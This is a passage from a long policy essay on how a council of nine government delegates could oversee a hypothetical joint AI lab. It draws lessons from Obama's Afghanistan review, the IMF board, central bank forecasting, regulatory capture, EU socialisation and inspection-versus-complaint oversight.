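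In the end Obama dictated his own six-page "terms sheet". He sent 30,000 troops and set a date to start withdrawing them. He changed the number and the timetable, which a civilian can set without help, but kept much of General McChrystal's strategy. The Gazette's *Finger pushing*, a newspaper reconstruction of the review, noted that the military could stress how much of McChrystal's vision had survived, while some civilian advisers could say they had redrawn it.

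Political risk, as well as limited knowledge, made it hard for President Obama to overrule his military advisers. Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) quotes the CIA director, Leon Panetta, as saying, "No Democratic president can go against military advice, especially if he asked for it". A government that overrules a lab's testers faces a similar risk, because the testers' written advice will become public if things go wrong.

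Much of the case rests on one reporter. Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), from which he adapted the article, draws on more than 100 people, most of them unnamed, and on meeting notes that White House aides shared with him. He also spoke to senior officers, but a review in the military journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly* cautions that the book isn't a comprehensive account. The book is good evidence that the president felt cornered, but weaker evidence that anyone set out to corner him. The president also had nine formal sessions, a large staff of his own and the power to dismiss the general, none of which the nine delegates have.

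### What secretariats get away with

Political scientists have long argued about whether the staff of international organisations steer governments in this way. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, collects studies that treat states as principals and the organisations as their agents. The agents have some room to pursue their own aims, and how much depends largely on the controls the states set up.

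In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore argued that the staff of international bureaucracies have a more independent kind of power, because they also define the problems that states then ask them to solve. The book draws on case studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN refugee agency and the UN Secretariat during the Rwandan genocide. IMF economists, for example, built the models used to work out what was causing a country's payments crisis, and so what would cure it. A government may never notice that the staff made a choice in how they defined the problem.

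Eckhard and Ege (2016) reviewed 83 books and articles from fifty years of this research. They found general agreement that international officials influence policy and that their influence varies with the political salience and scope of the decision, but continued disagreement about how officials exert influence and what drives them. Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2021) looked more closely at the methods in *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?*, which sets out the strategies that secretariats may use and the conditions that affect them.

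This evidence does not measure how often staff get the outcomes they want. In *Improving generalizability in transnational bureaucratic influence research*, Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2020) called the accumulated evidence impressive but hard to generalise from.

### The IMF's board

The IMF's Executive Board should be as able as any group of government delegates to resist staff influence over the options it sees. Its 24 directors represent all the member countries and work full time in Washington. In 2007 they had 240 staff and a budget of $59 million. The managing director, who runs the IMF's staff, also chairs the Board.

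The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Governance of the IMF* (2008) examined how well this arrangement worked. The office, which answers to the Board and not to management, drew on archives, interviews, 15 background papers and three surveys. It found that the Board largely reacted to what management presented. For example, when the IMF wrote a new medium-term strategy in 2006, management designed it and the Board mainly reviewed and approved it.

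Formally, any director on the IMF's Board can call a meeting or put an item on the agenda. Many Board members told the evaluators that this was hard to do and that management set the agenda. The managing director also appoints the secretary who administers the agenda. After a discussion, the chair's office writes the "summing up" to tell the staff what the Board has decided. More than four-fifths of Board members said that these texts were sometimes or often vague or contradictory. IMF staff replied that directors can ask for changes before a text becomes final and rarely contest it later.

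Directors had other reasons to go along. Their median term was 23 months, and they reported needing six months to a year to become fully effective. Asked whether they could criticise management and staff without fear of repercussions, 36% of Board members answered "rarely" or "only on some issues", as did 67% of those from low-income countries. Four-fifths of all Board members thought the Board did too little to assess management's performance.

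These are opinions, and only 57% of the Board members surveyed and 44% of senior staff replied. The evaluators also criticised the Board, although their office reports to it and might be expected to take its side. They said the Board spent so much time on day-to-day business that it neglected oversight. They also judged that the same centralised management made the IMF unusually fast and effective in a crisis.

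The report also shows that a few governments could bypass the agenda. In a major financial crisis, senior officials from these governments, often those of the G7 group of large rich economies, worked out a rescue with management in private calls and meetings. Most members were not involved until the Board received the finished package. Similarly, European and other G7 governments chose the managing director, and the Board confirmed their choice. *The Political Economy of International Organizations*, a broader review of research, likewise finds that such organisations often serve the interests of politicians as well as those of their own officials.

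Ten years later, *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018) found that many directors still thought management dominated decisions. Yet a clear majority of the Board members who answered its survey believed that influence broadly matched voting power, though only 29% of those asked responded. These findings are compatible if management and the largest shareholders settle matters between them. In a joint lab, the governments that pay most or host the computers could call the director before anyone drafts the forty-page paper, and the vote would then be a formality held mainly for the other governments.

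The IMF's directors have tried to influence proposals earlier. Kim and colleagues report that the share of the Board's hours spent in informal sessions, where directors can comment before a proposal is firm, more than doubled to 35%. Nine governments with ten days would not have time for such sessions after a bad test result. They would have to agree before anyone knows the result on which options the staff's paper must contain and which measures it must report.

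## How central bank committees depend on staff forecasts

Committees that set interest rates rely on their staff about as heavily as the IMF's Board does, but their members are better equipped to argue with staff because many are professional economists and some have run research departments. Unusually, staff and policymakers both record their forecasts, so anyone can later check against official statistics whose were closer.

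### What the Federal Reserve's staff prepare

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Its voting members are the governors of the Federal Reserve Board and five of the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Before each of the committee's eight regular meetings a year, the Board's staff write a forecast of growth, unemployment and inflation and draft a set of policy alternatives. Members get the forecast first and then the alternatives, both in the two weeks before the meeting.

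Each alternative is a complete draft of the statement the committee could publish. There are usually at least three, running from the lowest interest rates to the highest. The outer options could be flanking, but they have real supporters, since members have sometimes voted against the majority because they wanted something closer to one of them.

The members can't rewrite the staff's forecast, but they can publish their own projections that contradict it. They can comment on draft statements before the meeting and change the wording during it. Each Reserve Bank president also has a research department that doesn't answer to the Board's staff. The equivalent for a delegate to the nine-government lab would be a second AI lab in the delegate's own country.

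### Do the policymakers improve on the staff?

Christina and David Romer made use of these separate forecasts in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008). Twice a year, the committee reported its members' forecasts to Congress, and the members had seen the staff's forecast before settling on their own. The Romers compared both with what actually happened between 1979 and 2001. As the committee's forecast, they took the middle of the range that contained most members' forecasts. They then estimated this equation:

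outcome = a + b × (staff forecast) + c × (committee forecast) + error

The weights b and c are the ones that would have given the best prediction. If a is zero and the weights add up to 1, the best prediction is the staff forecast plus a share c of the distance to the committee's forecast. For example, if the staff expect inflation of 3% and the committee expects 4%, the best prediction is 3.5% when c is 0.5. When c is zero, the committee's forecast adds nothing to the staff's, and the best prediction is 3%.

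For inflation and unemployment, the Romers found that b was essentially one and c essentially zero. The result for growth was less clear. They also found that the gap between the two forecasts helped predict unusual moves in interest rates, which suggests the committee acted on its disagreements with the staff.

Members may have useful knowledge even if their forecasts get a weight of zero, because the staff may already have included that knowledge in their own forecast. The Reserve Banks, for instance, pass on what they hear from local businesses. The sample is also small, with fewer than fifty rounds of forecasts. In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Christina Romer called the work a first pass at the topic with limited data.

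The result has not held up in later data. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that policymakers improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. A second judgment is most useful at such times, though these policymakers had research departments to support them.

### Forecasting the worst case

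The Romers may also have treated the committee's forecasts as predictions when the committee didn't intend them that way. Ellison and Sargent (2012), in *A Defense of the FOMC*, assume that the committee doubts the staff's model, considers how things would go if the model were wrong in a damaging way, and picks a policy that would work tolerably well even then. In their account, the committee's published forecast describes this worst case, not what it expects to happen. Their 2009 draft, *A defence of the FOMC*, argues against running such forecasts in a "horse race" with ordinary ones. They use a simple model of the economy to show that a committee behaving this way could produce the Romers' findings.

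Suppose the lab's staff expect the AI model to complete 40 break-ins at the next test, under the limit of 50. A delegate who doesn't trust the prediction plans for 55 and asks for the test to be held in one week instead of two. If the model then completes 41, the staff's forecast was closer, but the delegate may still have been right to ask. A delegate can plan for a bad case without knowing more than the staff, but needs some idea of how wrong they could be, which has to come from expertise or from a record of their past errors.

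The defence shows that a sensible committee could have produced these forecasts, but not that the FOMC's members were thinking this way. They had given Congress the numbers as forecasts. If policymakers can explain any bad forecast afterwards as a worst case, no record of errors can show that they forecast badly. A council could avoid this by writing down, before the result is known, both the number it expects and the worst case it is guarding against.

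### One forecast for nine people

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, like the invented lab's council. Five work at the Bank. The finance minister appoints the other four from outside, and each of these four has two Bank staff to help. Until recently, members and staff built a single forecast together, and the committee published it as its "best collective judgement".

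After the Bank of England, like most forecasters, failed to predict the inflation that followed the pandemic, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), the staff started five to six weeks before the vote by updating the previous quarter's forecast. Committee members joined them two or three weeks later, questioned the main assumptions, added their own judgments and approved the result in the week before the vote. They could influence the forecast while it was taking shape, whereas the nine delegates get a finished paper. But a member who disagreed with the forecast had no formal way to dissent from it, and could only vote differently on interest rates or explain their view in a speech.

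Bernanke thought highly of the staff but not of their tools. The Bank's main economic model, COMPASS, assumed that people always expect inflation to settle at 2% in the long run, and it tended to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. It had no detailed account of energy or finance. The staff no longer used it to predict the effects of a change in interest rates, and they filled the gaps with other models, a good deal of judgment and manual work. The forecasting system's problems made every forecast slower to produce, which left the staff little time to fix them.

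The Bank's staff built each forecast on the last one, and judgments added in one round usually stayed in the next. Bernanke warned that this could hide a fault in the models or a real change in the economy.

The forecast also rested on standing assumptions that the members didn't necessarily believe. In February 2021, the Bank assumed by convention that the furlough scheme, which kept people in their jobs during the pandemic, would expire on schedule, although a renewal was widely expected. The government renewed it shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than forecast. A delegate reading a lab's test report could similarly be misled by a convention that every specialist knows to discount.

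Bernanke recommended putting less weight on the central forecast, the single path the Bank published as its main projection. He wanted the committee and staff to agree on alternative scenarios early in each round. These could show the effect of different interest rates, a jump in energy prices, or a mistake in one of the committee's main assumptions about the economy. The last kind would help the nine governments most. Their paper could set out what the council should do if the staff have misread the 22 near misses and the true score is 53.

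### Three scenarios and no central forecast

The Bank of England (2024) committed itself to acting on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. According to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the forecast now starts as a staff proposal, and a majority of the committee need only agree that it is a "reasonable baseline". In November 2025, according to the accountancy firm MHA's briefing *Managing the 'NAsTY' Era*, each member also began explaining their own view on the day of the decision. These two changes make it easier to tell what the staff thought from what the members thought. The staff have also improved how the model handles energy and now review the economy's productive capacity more often.

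In April 2026, during an energy shock, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee, shows how much depended on the choice of those three. The scenarios differed in how far energy prices would rise and how strongly wages and other prices would respond. Each factor had three settings, which gave nine possible combinations. The Bank published only the three in which both factors were at their mildest, both were in the middle or both were at their most severe, so a reader couldn't separate the two effects.

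Taylor added the forecast that the Bank's traditional method would have produced, and it fell between the mildest scenario and the middle one. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, has pointed out that people tend to treat the middle of an odd number of scenarios as the central one. Anyone who did so in April would have expected a worse shock than the traditional forecast showed. So replacing a single forecast with several scenarios still leaves someone with agenda control.

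Scenarios also leave a committee dependent on the staff's baseline. The staff construct each one as a departure from a central case, so a mistake in the central case can spoil them all. Taylor says the Bank's forecasts erred in one direction from February 2025 to February 2026, with inflation repeatedly turning out lower than predicted and the economy weaker. He partly blames the practice of taking the future path of interest rates from financial markets. He also thought this path implied policy that was too tight, so he isn't neutral. Former members interviewed for Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* still think scenarios suit such uncertain times.

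Much of the reform is unfinished. Lombardelli said in *Managing the present, shaping the future*, her first speech as deputy governor for monetary policy, that the Bank had "a long way to go". In 2026, Taylor was still asking for a version of COMPASS with a better account of the labour market.

### Could the committee notice a wrong forecast?

A committee can follow good staff advice without depending on its staff, provided it would notice bad advice in time to do something about it. It is dependent if it would learn of the error only when the staff told it. As with rubber-stamping, the committee's voting record won't show whether it is dependent.

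Members of the Bank of England's committee noticed that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly, and for longer, than the models allowed. They adjusted the forecast, but not by enough. The Bank found that its medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were still repeatedly too low after 2022.

The Bank of England speech *Forecast errors* quotes an earlier reviewer, David Stockton, who found that the committee had persistently predicted too much growth and too little inflation after the financial crisis. Stockton noted in the Bank's *Review of the Monetary Policy* that some of the weaknesses may have been hard to detect in calmer times. A few years without a bad surprise are therefore poor evidence that a committee would notice one coming.

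Comparing the Bank's forecast with outside forecasts would not have helped much either. A member who did so in 2021 would have been reassured to find that they agreed, but both were wrong by similar amounts. Bernanke reports that the Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.60 points between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. Outside forecasters' typical error rose from 0.62 to 4.67 points. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.97, where 1 would mean that they moved exactly together.

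The staff did no worse than anyone else. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. But experts who use similar data and methods can all be wrong together, so a second opinion from one of them is less useful than it seems.

Committees learn of errors in staff forecasts mainly from official statistics. In December 2008, according to Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic*, the Federal Reserve's staff expected unemployment to peak at 8.2% at the end of 2009. Unemployment was already above that level by March 2009 and reached 10% that October, so even people without training in economics could see that the forecast was wrong.

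### Where the comparison with an AI lab fails

When a lab's staff predict that a run is safe to resume, the council can find out whether they are right only by letting it resume, and even then it learns little. Ten runs would all pass without disaster about 90% of the time if each carried a 1% risk, and about 99% of the time if each carried a 0.1% risk. The council would probably see no disasters at either of two such labs, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

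The council can, however, score the staff's predictions of their own test results if the founding agreement makes them write down each prediction before running the test. If the staff predicted 15 completed break-ins and the model completed 31, every delegate could see that they had misjudged how fast it was improving. The council could also compare the staff's predictions with a simple rule, such as "the same gain as last time". Simple methods are sometimes more accurate than experts. The Bank of England found that, for unemployment in the quarter of publication, the typical error of a statistical model using only past unemployment was about 30% of the Bank's own, partly because of the Bank's furlough assumptions.

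The council couldn't tell from such a record whether the test measures the right danger. The staff would also be assessing their own work, whereas a central bank doesn't compile the inflation figures used to check its forecasts.

The Romers' result is also a poor argument for deferring to a lab. The Federal Reserve's economists have little to gain from a forecast that is too high or too low, while the lab's staff want their run to resume. A rate-setting committee can also usually correct a mistake at its next meeting, but a council can't correct one after someone has stolen its model. Ellison and Sargent's case for planning around the worst outcome therefore seems stronger for the lab than for the central bank.

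Economists outside a central bank use much the same official statistics as its staff, and the Bank of England has published the code and data behind its forecast evaluation. The nine delegates can ask any outside expert about the stopped run, but that expert won't have seen the 22 near misses unless the lab opens its files.

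## How delegates come to share the staff's view of the world

A delegate who wants to understand the 22 near misses could spend more time at the lab. After three years of visits, she would know the testers by name and ask better questions than an expert who had never been there. She might also have begun to think as the testers do. Suppose she arrived believing that the council should count every near miss as a completed break-in, and now agrees with the staff that the model lacked the skill for the last step. Her change of mind could be the result of learning from the staff or of being captured by them.

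Cognitive capture occurs when overseers adopt the assumptions of the organisation they oversee without independent reason to accept them. Several writers use the idea to explain why regulators went along with the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who described officials absorbing an industry's aims and its perception of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, used the term for supervisors who worked with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the rules.

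### Captured or taught?

A delegate who takes a bribe knows she is voting against her own judgment. At first, so does a delegate who votes with management because she hopes to work at the lab later. But people tend to bring their beliefs into line with their conduct, as Kwak points out, so she can come to sincerely believe that management is right. Governments can ban gifts and make delegates wait some years before joining the lab, but neither rule would catch a delegate who has taken nothing, wants nothing and votes as she thinks right. Kwak adds that her view is harder to change than a corrupt delegate's, because nobody can win her over with a better offer.

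Honest learning is hard to tell from capture. The staff know more than the delegate, so if she learns from them she will often move toward their view, and never doing so would suggest she was learning poorly. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part of writing his paper was distinguishing this kind of capture from plain ideology.

One way to tell the difference is to ask the delegate for the best argument against her present view. If the staff have taught her, she can explain how a trivial formatting problem could have stopped the model and what the testers did to rule that out. If she can say only that some people are nervous about AI, she has probably taken over the conclusion without the reasons. A clever delegate might recite an argument she no longer takes seriously, so it also helps to ask what would change her mind. She might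 say she would change it if the testers relaxed the answer format and the model then finished even five of the 22.

A delegate's values are another clue to whether she has come to share the staff's view. Test records can show why a model failed, but not how much risk of a catastrophe is worth taking to keep up with a rival lab. If she now accepts a larger risk than she did three years ago, the evidence alone can't have persuaded her. She may have learned that a pause would set the lab back more than she thought, which is a fact about the lab. But if she has come to care more about that setback than her government does, her values have changed too.

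A delegate who follows the evidence should sometimes leave a briefing more worried than the staff who gave it, so it also matters whether she ever does.

All of this requires a record of each delegate's initial views. Delegates could write down on arrival what they believe about the tests and what risk they would accept, then answer the same questions every year.

### Identity, status and relationships

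Kwak calls his version of the problem cultural capture and begins with a court case. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was pending, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant they were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

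Kwak doesn't claim that this proves capture, since sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper for everyone. He wants to explain why regulators who had two plausible arguments in front of them so often preferred the banks' argument. He suggests that they were more easily persuaded by people they identified with, looked up to or knew.

People favour their own group even when its members were chosen at random. Kwak cites a study of a Swiss military training programme in which officers trusted members of their own randomly formed platoon more than they trusted others. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new US consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person worked for the bank's regulator, but replied, "No, I'm one of you." Such loyalties can cross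 borders. The chapter *The Culture of Central Banking* in *Financial Citizenship* quotes a speaker who felt more comfortable with other central bankers around the world than with ordinary Japanese people.

Status influences people even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and those players got better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Bank regulators faced a more serious version of this problem when banks asked to use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory backed by famous economists. A delegate is in much the same position when a celebrated researcher explains why the near misses don't matter.

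Relationships matter because people care what those around them think. In one study, supermarket cashiers' pace depended on the cashiers just behind them, who could watch them, but only if they often shared shifts. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a briefing at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak, who attended a similar briefing, reports that cookies were the only material benefit.

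These experiments mostly measure how people share small sums or whom they trust in a game, which is very different from how a regulator forms an opinion on bank capital. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, and he also lists ordinary causes of deregulation, such as presidents who appointed deregulators. Regulators have always had friends and admired successful people, so these pressures alone can't explain why rules loosened when they did. Kwak argues that the pressures grew stronger because finance became more complex and far better paid, which is plausible, but he hasn't measured the effect.

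He expects cultural capture to matter most when the industry has high status and an admired purpose, the issues are technical, and its people resemble the regulators and mix with them. A joint lab meets most of these conditions. Diplomats and AI researchers may have little in common at first, but the governments own the lab, and wanting it to succeed is part of a delegate's job. A delegate who feels he is on the same side as the lab's staff is therefore partly right, unlike a bank examiner who feels that way about the bankers he supervises.

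### What happened to officials in Brussels

Political scientists have tried to measure a similar effect in the European Union by asking whether officials who work in Brussels come to think of themselves as Europeans first. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the framework article for a group of such studies, distinguishes three reasons an official may go along with colleagues: to gain something (strategic calculation), because the job seems to require it (role playing), or because they have persuaded him (normative suasion). Only persuasion can amount to cognitive capture, though all three can produce the same vote.

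*The Janus Face of Brussels* (Lewis 2005) draws on 118 interviews to study the ambassadors and deputies who prepare the meetings of EU ministers. These envoys meet every week, stay for five years on average and don't let experts from their capitals, whom one participant called "spies", into the room. They describe a "dual loyalty", to their country and to reaching agreement. A German ambassador joked that people at home called him the permanent traitor, which in German sounds much like "permanent representative".

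The ambassadors' loyalty to the group affected what they fought for. In 1994 they negotiated a law letting EU citizens vote in local elections wherever in the Union they lived. Any government could have vetoed it. Denmark wanted to keep its rule that foreigners could vote only after living there for three years. The other ambassadors thought this violated equal treatment, and the Danish ambassador did little to defend it. Luxembourg got an exception because nearly 30% of its potential voters were citizens of other EU countries. The ministers adopted the law twelve days after the ambassadors had settled its substance.

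Lewis concedes that persuasion and calculation are often hard to separate, and his evidence comes largely from diplomats describing their own motives. The ambassadors had also grown close to one another, not to a technical staff. But the same thing could happen among the nine delegates. A delegate with a veto might object that the near misses look suspicious, fail to convince the other eight, and drop the point out of courtesy, even though they were no better able to judge it than she was.

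More time in Brussels doesn't seem to have this effect on everyone. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers compared national officials who attended the EU's working groups occasionally with others who spent most of their working time in them. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about how they ought to act there. The officials with more exposure were no more likely to see their task as serving a common European good, and experiences at home seemed to matter more.

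*Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) found much the same among senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive. These officials are permanent staff who are forbidden to take instructions from any government, so the Commission should be better placed than most institutions to change their loyalties. Hooghe used 198 responses from surveys in 1996 and 2002 to score officials from 1 to 7 on their support for European over national authority. Each extra year of service went with a rise of 0.014 points, a rate at which moving from a neutral 4 to a mildly favourable 5 would take 71 years. The rise was too small to distinguish from no effect.

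Officials who had joined before the age of thirty moved faster, at 0.077 points a year, and would need about 13 years to move one point. Across the whole group, the best predictor of a favourable view was coming from a federal country. Officials from Germany or Belgium were already used to sharing power between levels of government, and were more favourable than those from Britain or France. Officials who had spent more years in a national civil service tended to be less favourable.

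The Commission's officials were still more pro-European than the public. Their backgrounds explained more of this difference than their time at the Commission did, but an observer who compared only those two groups might have concluded that the Commission had converted its staff. Likewise, if delegates to a lab agree with its staff more than their ministries do, the governments may have sent enthusiasts. The choice of delegates may therefore matter more than the length of their terms.

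These surveys compared people with different amounts of experience instead of following the same people over time, and officials who disliked Brussels may have left. Beyers says that interviews before, during and after a posting would be better. The surveys also covered values, such as views on who should govern Europe, but not technical claims. A delegate might keep all of her country's caution and still accept, in her first week, the staff's assumption that a near miss is a failure. She would then vote to resume because she believed the true score was 31. So a change in a delegate's values is a warning sign, but stable values don't show that she judges the facts independently.

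### Serving the IMF and a country at once

By law, the IMF's executive directors cast the votes of the member countries that choose them, but they are also officials of the Fund, which pays them. Many represent a group of countries and must cast all of the group's votes as a block, so they can't simply carry out one government's orders.

There is little evidence that this leads to capture, though it seems likely to. Many Board members told the IMF's evaluators that they feared repercussions, which suggests intimidation more than capture, because directors who are afraid to voice criticism still hold critical views. Most also wanted the Board to assess management more, which would be surprising if they had come to share management's view of everything. The evaluators' survey didn't test whether they had adopted the staff's economics. If they had, they would also have adopted its blind spots,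 including the groupthink among IMF staff before the 2008 crisis.

### When a shared outlook does harm

Closeness to the staff also has advantages. Kwak notes that the relationships behind cultural capture can help people share information. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, staff have no reason to be vague with a delegate who has come to want exactly what they want.

If such a delegate decides the size of the next run, she chooses what the staff would have chosen, so her government has in effect delegated the decision to them. As with delegation, the government gains when the staff's bias is small. It loses when the bias is large, or when a run that is too big would do much more harm than one that is too small. Capture may therefore be harmless or even useful in ordinary business, but harmful in the dangerous decisions that governments reserve for themselves. This assumes the staff know the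 right answer. If they are wrong about the near misses, a delegate who shares their assumptions won't notice.

### Rotation, briefings and pairs

The usual precaution is to replace delegates before they settle in. Hooghe's study of the European Commission offers some support for this. Service in the Commission's more powerful departments did not make officials more supranational. She attributes this to mobility, since about three-quarters of the top officials she interviewed in 1996 had left or changed departments by late 2001. After a scandal in 1999, the Commission began requiring top officials to change posts every five to seven years.

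The council loses knowledge when delegates rotate out. IMF directors estimated that they spent between a quarter and half of a typical term learning the job. If the nine delegates serve two years and need one year to learn, four or five of them will be learning at any given time. With four-year terms, it would be about two. The staff stay, so the council relies on them to remember past events. If no delegate was there the last time a run stopped, only the staff can say how their assurances turned out.

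Rotating delegates may also address the wrong problem. By Hooghe's figures, values hardly change in four years. But new delegates need technical assumptions to start from, and the staff are the nearest source, so replacing an experienced delegate brings in someone who depends on the staff even more.

Home ministries can give a delegate a second opinion, but this takes time. Suppose the forty-page paper reaches the capitals on day one, advisers there need five days to study it, and the ministries need two more to agree on instructions. That leaves two days for nine governments to negotiate from positions they set before hearing one another. If an adviser finds a gap in the test report on day six, the staff have almost no time to fill it. The ministry's briefing may also not be independent if most of what the ministry knows about the lab came from its delegate.

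A government could save some of that time by settling questions of value, such as how much risk it will accept and what a delay is worth, months before any test. Its delegate could then concentrate on the facts, and the government would notice if she began to argue for a different level of risk. Without such instructions, she has more freedom to drift toward the staff's view. Beyers suggested that officials whose governments give them unclear positions may find it easier to adopt a European role, because they have little of their own to defend.

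A government can also send two people, as CERN's member states do, one to judge the science and one to speak for the ministry. The scientist can question the staff, and the official has no professional ties to them. But the scientist probably trained with people like the staff and admires the same researchers, so the pressures Kwak describes are strongest on the person whose judgement the official relies on. Eighteen people also take longer to agree than nine, and few governments can spare someone who has trained a large model. Pairing a long-serving delegate with a newcomer who attends only for reserved decisions would keep knowledge of past decisions on the council, but the newcomer would spend much of the ten days catching up.

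Any delegate could do a simpler exercise in an afternoon: before the vote, she could write down the best case against the way she means to vote. Kwak cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses of their own cases. This removed each side's bias in its own favour and made it easier for them to settle. But a delegate can list only the weaknesses she knows about, so she won't include the possibility that the answer format stopped the model if nobody has told her about it.

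## Regular inspection and oversight by complaint

A delegate who knows nothing about the answer format can learn of the fault from an inspector the council sends to the lab, or from someone who already knows about it. Political scientists call regular inspection "police-patrol oversight", and they call oversight that starts only when an insider or a third party reports a problem "fire-alarm oversight". McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) used the two terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* to explain why the US Congress seemed to inspect government agencies so little.

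### Why legislators wait for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz assume that Congress can use either method or both. They also assume that its members want credit from the voters and groups who might support them, and that agencies will usually give way when Congress objects, because they depend on Congress for their powers and money.

A member of Congress who regularly inspects an agency spends most of her time on decisions that hurt nobody she represents. She can examine only a sample, so she misses many of the harmful ones. A complaint brings her a case that somebody already cares about, and she can take credit for fixing it. The person complaining has usually done much of the work of finding the problem, at their own expense. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), complaints also make headlines, while routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes.

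McCubbins and Schwartz attributed Congress's apparent neglect of oversight to a preference for responding to complaints, which benefited its members more than regular inspection. Their theory doesn't fully explain how Congress conducts oversight, since its committees also do a great deal of routine oversight that no complaint prompted.

A delegate to a joint lab has incentives similar to an elected official's, because her ministry will hardly notice a year of inspections that found nothing.

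The argument holds only if someone outside the agency suffers the harm or sees it coming, can trace it to the agency, and is free to speak. A farmer who loses a subsidy meets all three conditions, and the agency can still pay him after he complains.

### Who would notice trouble in a secret lab?

Almost nobody outside the nine-government lab could tell that the 22 near misses hid a score of 53. The people most at risk from the model, such as the staff of a hospital whose computers it might break into, may not know it exists. They would complain only after the break-in, when someone might already have copied the model, and no council ruling could undo that.

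People outside the lab can detect some problems. For example, operators of the data centre that hosts the lab's processors can tell whether a run that should have stopped is still using the processors, even if they know nothing about AI. But only the staff and perhaps some contractors see early on what the model can do, and they work for the management they would be complaining about.

Even a well-founded complaint achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that oversight procedures may reduce legislators' need to intervene in an agency's decisions, but don't remove it. When a tester reports that the score may be wrong, nine delegates who can't check the claim have to decide how to respond.

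### When the council can believe a complaint

The delegates can still learn something from who is complaining. Scholars had disagreed about whether oversight was enough to stop expert officials from systematically misleading legislators. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, argue that this depends on whether legislators can learn from what others tell them. They can if the person raising the alarm wants much the same things as they do, or if the penalty for lying or the burden of speaking up is great enough to deter false alarms.

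Suppose one training run in ten has a serious problem. One member government has a national lab that gains from every delay at the joint lab, so the government complains about every bad run and about half of the good ones. In 100 runs it complains 55 times and is right 10 times, or 18%. A tester with nothing to gain reports four of the ten bad runs and, by mistake, two of the 90 good ones, so two-thirds of the tester's reports are right. If the government doesn't complain about a run, the run has no serious problem. The tester's silence is much weaker evidence, because six of the 94 unreported runs have a serious problem. It lowers the risk only from 10% to about 6%.

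The council could fine governments for false complaints. If a delay is worth €2 million to the national lab and inspectors would expose half of the false complaints, the fine has to exceed €4 million to deter them. If inspectors would expose only one in ten, it has to exceed €20 million. A council without capable inspectors can't identify false complaints, so it can't do much to make its members' complaints credible.

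Fining staff for raising concerns that turn out to be wrong would be a mistake. If a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the answer format stopped the model, that concern will probably turn out to be wrong, but the council would very much want to hear it. The council should punish only statements that the person knew to be false.

### What each method would catch

Suppose 80% of problems have a witness, and half of witnesses report what they know. Complaints then catch 40% of problems. If better protection persuades three-quarters of witnesses to report, the figure rises to 60%. It can't exceed 80% however well the lab treats witnesses, because nobody knows about the other 20% of problems.

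Now suppose that inspectors come every three months and have a 50% chance of finding a problem on each visit. If a problem begins at a random time, the first visit comes 1.5 months later on average. Inspectors need two visits on average to find the problem, which adds three months and brings the average time to 4.5 months. With monthly visits and the same chance of finding the problem, the average is 1.5 months.

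A training run may be over by then. The table assumes a three-month run in which a problem begins at a random moment. It also assumes that witnesses who report do so at once, and that inspections and complaints succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Method | Problems found before the run ends |
|---|---|
| Quarterly inspection | 25% |
| Monthly inspection | 56% |
| Complaints | 40% |
| Quarterly inspection and complaints | 55% |
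| Monthly inspection and complaints | 74% |

The calculation probably overstates how well inspection works, because it gives the inspectors a fresh 50% chance of finding a problem on each visit. Inspectors who can't recognise a problem in March probably won't recognise it in April. If they can't recognise half of all problems, monthly visits find 42% of problems, rather than 56%, before the run ends, and more frequent visits wouldn't uncover the half they can't recognise.

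In the nine-government case, the model could reach the agreed limit in two weeks at its recent pace, so neither method is quick enough. Even inspectors who visit monthly would take about six weeks, on average, to find a problem. This is one reason to also require reports of specified events, which don't depend on when inspectors visit or whether someone has the courage to complain.

### Time to build and time to check

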